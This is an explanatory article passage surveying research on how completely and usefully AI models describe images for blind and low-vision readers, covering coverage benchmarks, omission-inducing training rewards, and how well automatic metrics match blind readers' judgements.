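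The wording of the request mattered too. Descriptions requested "in detail" averaged 317 words and scored 33.8 points higher than those requested as very short, which averaged 21 words. Asking for a very long description raised the average to 471 words but added only 0.35 points. Giving the models the list of kinds of information to cover usually lowered their scores, because they tended to fill it in like a form. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 90.3% to 83.2%.

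### Recent models and the cost of length

*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including several released in 2026, with 25,650 questions about 346 images, or about 74 per image. Software first divided each image into regions, including the background. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded the details of each region, and then Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote questions about them. Three annotators spent more than 200 hours checking the questions, or about 28 seconds on each.

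Every model received the same request, "Please describe this image in detail." Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then answered the questions from the descriptions. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Density is the percentage points of correct answers per ten tokens, averaged over the images.

| Model | Questions answered | Questions answered correctly | Tokens per image | Density |
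|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 68.7% | 561 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.7% | 63.1% | 433 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.3% | 61.9% | 409 | 1.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 54.4% | 349 | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.9% | 53.0% | 348 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 47.5% | 222 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36.4% | 34.4% | 173 | 2.55 |

Huang and colleagues call the first column "Coverage", but it includes wrong answers. The second column matches coverage as used here. For every model, between 92.7% and 94.5% of the answers given were correct, so the models differed mainly in how many questions their descriptions left unanswered. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions left about a quarter of the questions unanswered, although the answering model may have been overcautious on some of them.

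The models did worst on counts, camera features such as viewpoint and framing, and attributes such as colour, shape and material. They did better at conveying the type of scene and what things were. The weakness on attributes would matter a good deal to the shoppers Stangl and colleagues interviewed.

A similar test on video also found far more omissions than errors in GPT-4o's descriptions. In the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 used descriptions of videos to answer questions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, it got 26.2% right and marked 71.3% "not mentioned", which leaves about 2.5% wrong.

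A coverage score alone favours long descriptions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using the recall judge in *CAPability* (Liu et al., 2025) to test for hallucination, because wordy models mention more of the listed items and so would seem more accurate than they are. On CapProbe, Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions were about 2.5 times as long as GPT-5.5's and supported about 1.4 times as many correct answers.

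Gemini's average description would take about 2 minutes 20 seconds to hear and GPT-5.5's about 55 seconds, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 180 words a minute. Many screen reader users listen faster. Some of the length is avoidable, since Qwen3.5-397B got slightly more questions right than the smaller Qwen3.5-122B while using about a quarter fewer tokens.

Density helps detect padding but is a poor goal. GPT-4o had the highest average density and the lowest coverage, because the first few facts take few words and each further detail tends to take more. Like simple coverage, density ignores salience. Descriptions A and B of the rental photograph are both 11 words, so A has twice the density of B.

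CapProbe and CAPEval rank GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B in opposite orders on Coverage. GPT-5.5 leads on CAPEval, 72.8% to 68.5%, but trails on CapProbe, 50.5% to 60.4%. When only correct statements count, Qwen3-VL-32B leads on both, by 56.2% to 47.5% on CapProbe and by roughly 59% to 57.5% on CAPEval, although the CAPEval lead is too small to mean much.

The choice of answering model changes CapProbe scores even more. Huang and colleagues rescored the three best describing models with two other answering models. The share of correct answers based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions fell from 68.7% to 43.3% with one and rose to 78.2% with the other. Huang and colleagues think this is mainly because some answering models guess more readily when a description is incomplete. The three describing models stayed in the same order, which is reassuring, but three models is a small test.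 The scores are best for comparing describing models under the same answering model, and 68.7% is not the share of an image that Gemini describes.

Gemini's lead also calls for some caution, because the questions may favour the kinds of detail it tends to mention. Gemini recorded the details the questions are based on and helped write the questions. GPT-5.5 also helped write them and still came second to last, so writing questions does not guarantee a high score. Huang and colleagues leave a test with questions from other models to future work.

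### Choosing the better of two descriptions

Comparing whole descriptions avoids the need for a list. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked people to rate single descriptions from 1 to 5, but the ratings were too inconsistent. They then showed annotators an image with two descriptions and asked which was better. Annotators were told to judge how precise each description was and how much of the key information it covered, and to penalize hallucinations heavily. If both were about equally good, they were told to mark down one that was noticeably too long.

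Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 votes on descriptions by 14 models and by people. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, turns the votes into a score *s* for each describer, so that the chance of X beating Y depends on the difference between their scores:

P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*Y − *s*X))

Two describers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises the higher scorer's chance to 73%. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored level with the human writers or slightly ahead.

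The votes capture differences between accurate descriptions that a checklist misses. For a photo of a mural, one description mentioned "a woman" and another described a figure inspired by Asian art, possibly a deity. Both were accurate, but the annotators preferred the second because it was more informative. When two annotators voted on the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreements to different views about which parts of the image to emphasize. The annotators had to judge this without being told what the reader wanted to know.

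The votes came from sighted graduate students who work on language processing, so they cannot replace blind readers' judgements. They also show only which description people preferred, so a developer who wants to know what is missing has to read the descriptions.

The votes took 142 seconds each on average, and about 257 hours in total. Checking CapProbe's questions took somewhat less time, and anyone can reuse them for a new model. Human voting requires new votes for each new model, so Cheng and colleagues made an automatic version in which GPT-4o compares the new model's descriptions of 600 images with those of three fixed models. A test costs about $4, and the automatic ranking of models correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking.

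The automatic judge is less reliable on single pairs. GPT-4o matched the human vote, counting ties, about 63% of the time, compared with 58.5% for choosing the longer description. GPT-4o is much better than the length rule at ranking models overall, because its mistakes on single pairs favour particular models less.

Min and colleagues ran the automatic version on newer models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On a scale from −100 to 100, GPT-5.2 scored 70.0 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 87.3. The three fixed opponents date from 2024 and lose most comparisons, so the scores leave little room to tell the best models apart. Deleting details still lowered the score. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 21.2 to −14.7 after the correction system removed the claims it could not verify, even though the descriptions became more accurate.

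### Choosing and weighting the facts

Any coverage score depends on who listed what a description should mention, because omitting an unlisted detail, such as a small damp patch, does not lower the score. CompreCap's annotators labelled common objects, CAPEval's tried to record everything visible, and CaptionQA's questions follow the needs of particular tasks. CapProbe's questions cover only the regions that software found, an average of 5.4 per image, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how many important objects the software missed.

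Tang, Qi and colleagues try not to rely on what a human writer chose to mention in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026). They give the description to an image generator, and a vision-language model then answers questions about the generated picture. From Description A, a generator would probably draw a room with a sound ceiling, and the vision-language model would report no damage. That answer is closer to what the tenant would conclude than "not mentioned" is. But someone still has to choose the questions, and Tang and colleagues caution that the score also depends on the generator and the vision-language model.

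For a particular job, such as describing rental listings, the "must state" facts in the specification provide a better list than any general benchmark. With extra weight on those facts, the formula for coverage becomes:

weighted coverage = total weight of facts stated correctly ÷ total weight of all listed facts

Suppose the damp patch and the bucket each have a weight of 5 and the other four facts each have a weight of 1, for a total of 14. Description A then scores 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, and Description B scores 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. The exact weight is a matter of judgement, but any weight above 2 for the damp patch and the bucket puts B ahead.

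## Finding out why a model left something out

Description A of the rental photograph scores only 29% on weighted coverage because it omits the damp patch and the bucket. The score doesn't show why the model omitted them, and the right fix depends on the reason. The model may not have perceived the damp patch, or it may have perceived it and left it out. A privacy or content rule can also keep a model from stating a fact, though such a rule is more likely to apply to a face than to a ceiling. A sharper photo would help if the damp patch was too faint to make out, but not if the model was limited to one sentence.

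### Asking about the missing fact

The simplest test is to ask the model about the missing fact without giving the answer away. "What condition is the ceiling in?" is a better question than "Is there a damp patch on the ceiling?", because a model that tends to agree may say yes to the second even when the ceiling is dry. The following procedure builds on the better question, though nobody has tested these exact steps together.

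1. Check the file that the model received. An app may have shrunk or cropped the photo, or redacted it, which means removing or masking content because of a privacy or content rule.
2. Start a new conversation, so that the first description cannot influence the answer. Ask the open question about the same file several times, since answers vary.
3. Ask the same question about a similar photo with a sound ceiling. If the model reports damp there too, its correct answer about the first photo was probably a guess.
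4. Request the description again without the app's instruction or length limit, and see whether the fact appears.

| Answer to the direct question | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for both photos | The model can perceive the damp but left it out | Change the instruction or the length limit, and name damage as a "must state" fact |
| Wrong, or too vague to use | The model cannot make out the damp | Crop the photo to the ceiling, or take another |
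| A refusal | A content rule | Ask for the same kind of detail on a harmless subject |

A refusal is a form of abstention, which is a model's explicit statement that it cannot or will not give the information. A rule can also make a model leave something out without saying so, for example when it writes "a person" instead of a name it could supply. Comparing the model's responses to different images can help identify the cause. If it reads small print on a cereal box but not on an equally sharp photo of an identity card, a rule is a more likely cause than an inability to read small print.

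A correct answer shows that the model can detect the damp in the image when asked about it, but not that it did so while writing the description. This hardly matters for repairing the description, because the information was available either way.

### "Know but cannot tell"

Liu et al. built this test into CAPability, a benchmark of nearly 11,000 images and videos. Each item tests one fact, such as an object's colour or the number of objects of one kind. To avoid favouring conspicuous objects, the researchers had three models list everything in the picture and then picked from the list at random. GPT-4 Turbo marks the fact as correct, wrong or missing in the description. Precision counts only the facts that the description mentions. Recall, which Liu et al. call "hit", is the same as coverage.

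The researchers also turned each fact into a direct question about the image. Their "know but cannot tell" score compares the two results:

know but cannot tell = facts answered correctly but wrong or missing in the description ÷ all facts answered correctly

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 direct questions correctly. Its descriptions state 55 of those 80 facts correctly, get 5 wrong and leave out 20. The score is the share that are wrong or missing, which is 25 ÷ 80, or 31%. The 20 questions the model answered incorrectly don't count. If a rule makes the model leave a fact out of its description and also refuse the direct question, that fact doesn't count either.

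Liu et al. tested seven large models this way. The models scored similarly on the direct questions (67% to 71%) but ranged from 25% to 43% on "know but cannot tell". GPT-4o averaged 79.2% for precision, 56.5% for recall and 31.3% for "know but cannot tell". Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 77.3%, 60.4% and 25.2%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 25.7%, but the results in its table average 25.2%.)

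GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024. Four of the 13 tests behind these averages use video. On the nine image tests alone, "know but cannot tell" averages about 22% for GPT-4o and 19% for Gemini. The results also vary greatly with the kind of fact, as these six image tests of GPT-4o show. The "wrong" and "missing" columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Fact | Direct answer correct | Correct in description | Wrong in description | Missing from description | Know but cannot tell |
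|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 47.2% | 30.0% | 14.5% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Relative position | 79.5% | 55.7% | 5.9% | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| Colour | 72.5% | 64.7% | 8.8% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Camera angle | 71.6% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0% | 16.1% |
| Text in the image | 80.5% | 83.0% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Style | 79.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

The score counts both wrong statements and omissions. GPT-4o's descriptions always mentioned the camera angle, so its 16.1% score for angle consists entirely of wrong statements. For relative position, omissions far outnumber wrong statements. Measuring omissions alone means counting only the missing facts, which would lower the score in the example from 31% to 25%.

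The descriptions were right about text and style more often than the direct answers were. A wrong direct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could not detect the fact, so the question is worth asking in more than one way.

Telling a model to include a kind of fact doesn't guarantee that it will. Liu et al. asked GPT-4o for each object's name, number, colour and position, yet its descriptions lacked the number more than half the time. Some of these omissions are harmless, because the marking counts "some" or "various" as a missing number, and a reader may not care how many leaves are on the path.

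According to the benchmark's project page, *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues have released the direct questions and switched the marking to GPT-4.1, so developers can run the test on current models. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of training rewards, ran the description part on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8 for text in images but only 48.5 for numbers of objects, its lowest result on the nine image tests. Without the direct questions, these scores can't show whether the model failed to see something or saw it and left it out. For a newer model, CaptionQA comes closest to separating the two, by comparing GPT-5's direct answers with its descriptions.

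### How training encourages omission

Models learn to describe images partly from captions that people wrote, and people tend to skip what seems obvious. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these captions reflect the annotators' preferences, so a model that imitates them learns to leave out the same things. One of its examples is a description of a drink that omits the ice cubes. Older benchmarks had the same weakness, because a model gains little from mentioning anything that isn't in the reference caption when that caption is one short sentence.

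Every extra token takes computing time, which creates pressure to keep responses short. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that training on concise, correct examples produced models that used about 30 tokens per response, while Qwen3.5-4B used 1,284. The largest of the concise models was 69.1% accurate, compared with 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. Those figures are for benchmark questions, which specify the information wanted. When asked simply to describe a room, a model trained to be brief has to guess which facts to leave out.

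The training reward can also make silence the safer choice. Suppose a hallucination costs a model *h* points and an omission costs *m*, and the model puts the chance that the ceiling is damp at *p*. Mentioning the damp has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*h*, because it is a mistake only if the ceiling is dry. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *pm*. Mentioning it is therefore the better choice when:

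*p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

If hallucinations and omissions are penalized equally, the model should mention the damp when it is more than 50% sure of it. If a hallucination is penalized four times as heavily as an omission, the threshold rises to 80%, and a model that is 70% sure does better by leaving the damp out. If omissions are not penalized at all, the model never gains by mentioning the damp.

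### Better grounding or more caution

A model may hallucinate less because its statements match images better, or only because it makes fewer statements. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested this with a version of Qwen3-VL-32B that the researchers had already trained on long descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro. The model wrote eight descriptions for each of 10,000 images. Gemini gave each description a single score from 0 to 10, and further training made high-scoring descriptions more likely.

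Hallucinations fell quickly, at least partly because the descriptions became much shorter, and the number of missing facts rose. The effect was strongest when Gemini judged each description on its own. In that version, the model's average F1 on CAPability fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and its score for object counts fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

The researchers then replaced the overall score with a list of errors. The judge compares the model's description with one by Gemini, lists the differences, and checks each against the image. Either description can be wrong or incomplete, so the comparison text serves only to suggest where to look. With all errors weighted equally, one version of the reward is:

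reward = ½ − ½ × (model's errors − comparison's errors) ÷ number of differences

Suppose the comparison description of the rental photograph matches Description A but adds the damp patch, the bucket and an invented fireplace. Of these three differences, two are omissions in Description A and one is a hallucination in the comparison, so A's reward is ½ − ½ × ⅓, or 0.33. If the model adds the damp patch and the bucket to Description A, only the fireplace still differs and the reward rises to 1.

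The researchers weighted errors by severity, with default weights of 1 for minor, 1.25 for moderate and 1.6 for severe errors. With these weights, the average F1 on CAPability rose from 69.5 to 71.5, and the model left out fewer facts than with the single score. The researchers also compared the default weights with two alternatives on 160 images with human-written descriptions.

| Weights for minor, moderate and severe errors | Hallucinations per image | Missing facts per image |
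|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first row and the last, the model drops one more real fact for every two hallucinations it avoids. That trade is worth making if the dropped fact is the plant, but not if it is the damp patch. The model could also avoid outright errors by hedging, so the reward penalizes repeated use of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be".

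Gemini wrote the comparison descriptions, judged the training and counted the final errors, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. Omissions were harder to judge than hallucinations. Gemini's per-image counts correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per image when it could consult the human descriptions, but only 0.44 without them. A judge given only the image and the description will therefore probably miss many omissions.

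Some methods for reducing hallucinations adjust a model's internal values while it writes, without retraining it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined one called VTI in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*. At each step, a model scores every possible next token, including one that ends the text. VTI narrowed the gap between the scores of the best ordinary token and the ending token, so the text tended to stop sooner. Stronger settings produced fewer hallucinations and shorter texts. Not all such methods shorten the text. Another one, Nullu, did not, but it made rare words more common.

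*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also cites research by Jung and colleagues (2025), who found that hallucination fixes tend to raise precision but lower recall. Developers who report a lower hallucination rate should therefore also report coverage and length.

### Rewarding completeness separately

*CCCaption* gives a model separate rewards for completeness and correctness. Four vision-language models write questions about each training image, and filtering leaves about ten per image. A judge model answers them from the description alone, and the share of correct answers is the completeness reward. For correctness, the system splits the description into at most five claims and the judge rates how well the image supports each one. The final reward is a weighted average of the two.

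Tang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with each reward alone and with both. They tested coverage and correctness in much the same way.

| Training reward | Coverage, images with text | Correctness, images with text | Coverage, charts | Correctness, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 82.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Correctness only | 40.5% | 83.6% | 71.6% | 68.1% |
| Completeness only | 47.9% | 81.9% | 74.6% | 65.8% |
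| Both | 55.3% | 83.1% | 75.1% | 66.7% |

On images with text, the correctness reward alone raised correctness by just over one point but lowered coverage by 9.7 points. It caused no such loss on charts, so the trade-off depends on the type of image. The completeness reward alone also lowered coverage on images with text, even though it was meant to raise it. The experiment used only one small model and two test sets, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but using both rewards gave the highest coverage on each set.

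As with the benchmarks, the model gains nothing by mentioning the damp if none of the questions concerns the ceiling.

### When the photo is the problem

Rewards can't make a model describe details that the photo doesn't capture clearly enough. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, studied this with household products, where the missing detail is often a flavour or an ingredient. They first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI description tools. Respondents rated how often they encountered each type of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate descriptions that lacked critical information were the most common, averaging 3.82, followed by inaccurate descriptions at 3.24 and completely made-up ones at 2.66.

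One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick, but the description included everything except the colour. Another could not find out whether a package held pork chops or neck bones because the tool described it only as meat.

The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. Of these, 729 were clean and 1,130 had flaws such as blur, rotation or part of the product out of frame. For each flawed photo, most of the original captioners could still describe it. A model's description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

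| Model | Clean photos | Flawed photos | Photos with several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.4% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 71.3% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.3% | 44.1% | 35.7% |
| Molmo 72B | 87.1% | 36.4% | 27.9% |

The high scores on clean photos suggest that the models could usually identify the products and that poor images caused much of the drop. Blur was the single flaw that lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy most, to 78.3%. Blur and rotation together lowered it to 57.3%. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may handle flawed photos better.

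Like "know but cannot tell", this measure counts omissions and false statements together. Llama described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as Lemon Head candy and left out the rest. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. The prompt included an instruction to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged such guesses. A model that fails to perceive something can state a confident error instead of leaving the detail out, and the direct question may only produce another guess.

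A second photo is often the best check. Models misidentified a box of Mucinex in a blurred, rotated photo that cut off half of the "M", but identified it correctly in another blurred, rotated photo that showed the whole letter.

But people need to know what to change before they take another photo. About two-thirds of those who answered said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why a tool had rejected a photo. One explained that after being told a picture is unclear, they still don't know whether the problem is the lighting, the placement or the angle.

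## Checking whether scores predict usefulness to blind readers

A developer who has changed a model to leave out less still has to check whether its descriptions are more useful. Asking blind readers after every change is slow, so most developers rely on automatic scores. Researchers can test such a score by having people rate a set of descriptions and computing the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. The result depends on who gave the ratings. The votes behind CapArena, for example, came from sighted students.

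### How the common metrics work

The reference-based metrics researchers use most for image descriptions are BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, according to *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024). Like CIDEr, all three compare a description with human-written references.

BLEU counts how many of the description's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in the references. It lowers the score if the description is shorter than the references. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and other forms of the same word, and lowers the score when the matches come in a different order. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

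Suppose the only reference for the rental photograph is Description A, which lists the sofa, window, plant and floor. Two other descriptions then get the scores below. BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches, and BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of two, three and four words.

| Description | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the damp patch and the bucket | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| D: the furnishings and an invented fireplace | 85% | 61% | 83% |

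Description B shares only the word "a" with the reference. Description D leaves out the leak and includes a nonexistent fireplace, but it repeats nearly all of the reference's wording. A second reference that mentioned the leak would raise B's score without lowering D's, because these metrics credit a match with any one reference.

CLIPScore is a referenceless metric. CLIP turns the image and the description into two lists of numbers, which it treats as directions in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values raised to zero:

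CLIPScore = max(cos(image, description), 0)

By this measure, "a sofa" fits the rental photograph whether or not the ceiling leaks. CLIP also uses only the first 77 tokens of the text and usually crops the image to its center, which could remove the ceiling from a tall phone photo.

### The same picture in different articles

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles for *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*. A photo of a church, for instance, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Online workers, who were not told what to include, wrote 272 descriptions of the images in these contexts, with an average length of 25 words.

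Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each one. They read the article, then scored the description from 1 to 5 on overall quality, how well they could imagine the picture, and whether the details were relevant. They also rated whether it had too much irrelevant detail and how well the image suited the article. Fifty-nine sighted people did the same without seeing the image, then saw it and could change their ratings.

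The two groups' ratings correlated on every question. Among the BLV raters, relevance to the article predicted overall quality about as strongly as being able to imagine the picture did. One of the paper's examples is an image of a park with a gazebo and a sculpture. A description of the gazebo helps in an article on gazebos but not in one on sculpture.

BLV raters tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Sighted raters showed no such tendency.

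CLIPScore was good at detecting mismatches, averaging 0.73 for descriptions with the right image and 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the pairings. But among descriptions with the right image, its scores were almost unrelated to quality. The researchers also tried a version that adds the description's similarity to the article and its similarity to what the image contributes beyond the article. The table gives each version's correlation with overall quality.

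| Raters | CLIPScore | Version that includes the article |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Including the article raised the correlation with every group's ratings, which is encouraging. But with only 68 descriptions, a correlation below about 0.24 could easily be chance, so the BLV correlation of 0.20 is weak evidence. Even taken at face value, it accounts for only 4% of the variation in BLV ratings, less than a character count would.

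Another metric, SPURTS, scores the text without using the image. It correlated with the ratings from blind and low-vision people, but mostly because longer texts scored higher. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in ratings, and adding SPURTS raised that to only 16.6%.

### Whose ratings the metrics match

Kapur and Kreiss used the same ratings to test reference-based metrics. They scored each of the 68 descriptions against the other human-written descriptions of the same image in the same article. METEOR, ROUGE-L and all four versions of BLEU correlated better with the ratings from sighted people than with those from BLV people.

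Length may be part of the reason, since none of the metrics correlated with it and neither did the sighted ratings. Context may matter too. In an analysis of 250 examples, Kapur and Kreiss added references written for the same image in other articles. Most correlations with BLV ratings fell, while those with sighted ratings tended to rise, though the pattern varied between metrics. A third analysis, with 1,956 examples, changed the number of references. More references generally helped METEOR, ROUGE-L and the versions of BLEU that count longer runs of words, but made BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 worse.

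These sample sizes can mislead, because all the BLV ratings come from the same 16 people. Kapur and Kreiss caution that the dataset is small, covers only Wikipedia, and has few descriptions with as many as eight references. An average of four people's ratings is also noisy, which lowers its correlation with any metric. The study is a good reason not to assume that these metrics are neutral, but it can't establish how large the bias is.

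An and colleagues studied descriptions written by models instead of people. As Nagarajan (2026) reports in *CANVAS*, they found that automatic metrics captured blind and low-vision participants' preferences only weakly. Participants also varied widely in whether they rated descriptions as detailed or concise enough, and they did not consistently prefer any one model. This disagreement accounts for some of the weak correlation, because no single score can match readers who disagree.

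### Making descriptions worse on purpose

A metric can correlate with ratings for the wrong reasons, as SPURTS did. In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) looked for such problems by damaging descriptions, images or contexts in ten ways, each of which should lower the score. They began with 204 alt texts from Wikipedia, which online workers rated before and after seeing the image. Most of the metrics they tested correlated at about 0.4 with the ratings made after seeing the image.

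None of the metrics passed all ten checks. The table shows how often two of them, CLIP and Frozen, correctly gave a lower score in five of the checks. This version of CLIP includes the article. Frozen uses a language model to estimate how likely the description is, given the image and the article.

| Change | CLIP | CLIP after further training | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another image's description | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
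| Use another image's article | 43.9% | 48.8% | 58.5% |
| Add a conspicuous object to the image | 100% | 100% | 53.7% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 80.5% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Repeat the whole description | 65.9% | 100% | 0% |

Frozen never lowered the score when a description repeated itself, probably because repeated text is easy to predict, even though a screen reader user would have to listen to it all again. CLIP improved greatly when the researchers trained it on the damaged examples and the human ratings, although its correlation with the ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. It still gave a lower score for the wrong article only about half the time.

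Adding an object to the image tests for omission, because the unchanged description now leaves something out. CLIP's perfect result may reflect how odd the edited images looked rather than the gap in the description, since the additions were things like a golden crown pasted at random into the picture. Such objects are also much harder to miss than a damp patch.

### Newer model judges

Unlike CLIPScore, a language model can read a long description and take account of instructions about the reader. That ought to make it a better judge, but the important test is still whether its scores match blind readers' judgments.

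Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, built VL-Guide-S, a judge for descriptions that help people walk through streets and buildings. They first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions for fear, whether they could act on them, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The participants wanted a brief overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings to watch out for cars of little use.

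Kim and colleagues thought collecting thousands of ratings from BLV people was impractical, so 25 sighted annotators scored the descriptions used for testing, and GPT-4o mini scored the training examples. Sighted annotators can't report a blind person's fear, so they replaced the question about fear with checks for hazards and hallucinations. VL-Guide-S matched the resulting scores better than the other judges they tested, and it was much faster than judges that write out their answers.

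This is a sensible use of a small group's advice, but it mainly shows agreement with sighted people applying that advice. Blind people may judge usefulness differently. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), a small study, blind and low-vision participants rated instructions as less useful than sighted participants did. However, the sighted participants could see the street, so they could notice when an instruction left out a hazard that a blind rater would have no way of knowing about.

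*AD4EDU* (2026) covers audio description, which is spoken narration of what a video shows. One of its judges compares a description of a moment in a lecture with several reference descriptions by independent describers. The prompt mentions a blind viewer, but the judge rates only how well the new description conveys "the same visual information as the references". Unlike BLEU, this method accepts different wording, and it can detect omissions that the references reveal, but it doesn't measure whether the information would help the viewer follow the lecture.

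A recent study by Nagarajan involved no listeners. It used readability formulas and word lists to compare 150 artwork descriptions written by three models, and left accuracy and usefulness to BLV listeners for later research. Only 16% to 18% of the descriptions used explicit layout words such as "left" or "background". This low share is a useful warning because a listener may struggle to picture a painting's arrangement without such words, but counting them can't show whether they are correct.

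### Longer, but not wordier

The preference for longer descriptions is largely compatible with blind users' complaints that AI descriptions are verbose, because a reader can find ten words too few and 165 too many. Descriptions in the Wikipedia study averaged 25 words, and the longest had 541 characters, or roughly 90 words. GPT-5.5's descriptions on CapProbe averaged about 165 words.

The extra words also have to add information. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) lengthened short descriptions from a photo dataset, either with padding or with more information. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the padded version begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". The informative version adds that they are young, sitting side by side and using Nintendo Wii wheels. Thirty online participants, who could see the pictures, preferred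 informative descriptions to padded ones of the same length.

The researchers also measured how specific each description was by using CLIPScore to rank 5,000 images by how well they matched it. The best possible rank for the correct image is 1. The correct image's average rank was 27 for the original descriptions, 12 for the informative ones and 34 for the padded ones. Among the originals, which people had written, longer descriptions were somewhat more specific. The model-written ones showed no such pattern. This suggests that BLV raters in the Wikipedia study may have liked the extra information in longer descriptions rather than the length itself, though nobody has tested this with the same raters.

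When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even after adjusting for length. Developers who need short descriptions may therefore want to try asking for concision before setting a character limit.

Specificity depends on the other images in the comparison. "A sofa" helps identify the rental photograph among photos of streets and animals. If the other photos also show living rooms, "a damp patch on the ceiling" helps much more than "a sofa" and is closer to what a tenant needs to know. But a harmless oddity, such as a purple lampshade, would also score well.

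It is also unclear how far blind and sighted readers really differ on length. In ContextRef, sighted workers gave longer descriptions higher ratings too.

### What a blind rater can't notice

Suppose two flats have identical living rooms, except that one has a leak, and a model writes Description A for photos of both. The description omits the most important fact in the photo with the leak, but nothing important in the other. A blind rater hears the same words each time and has no reason to rate them differently. More raters would make the average rating more precise, but it would still be the same for both.

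Ratings can reveal that a description lacks a detail the reader expects, such as the colour of a lipstick. Comparing two descriptions can also reveal details the reader didn't expect. For example, a tenant can learn about a damp patch if one description mentions it, but not if both omit it.

Satisfaction can be high even when many answers are wrong. Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues rated their satisfaction with the app's descriptions and answers 4.13 out of 5 on average, although 22.2% of its answers to their requests were incorrect and it abstained on another 10.8%. The 15 BLV participants in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reported checking descriptions in everyday use by taking new photos, comparing tools and asking other people. Someone rating a description of a stranger's photo usually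 can't do any of these.

Sighted people rating without the image are not a reliable substitute for blind raters. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had blind and sighted people evaluate answers from experts and models, with and without the image. Blind and low vision evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did, and extra details less relevant. In the Wikipedia study, hiding the image made little difference to how well sighted ratings agreed with those of blind and low vision people. The studies may differ because people wrote the Wikipedia descriptions while looking at the images, whereas the models in the later study often hallucinated.

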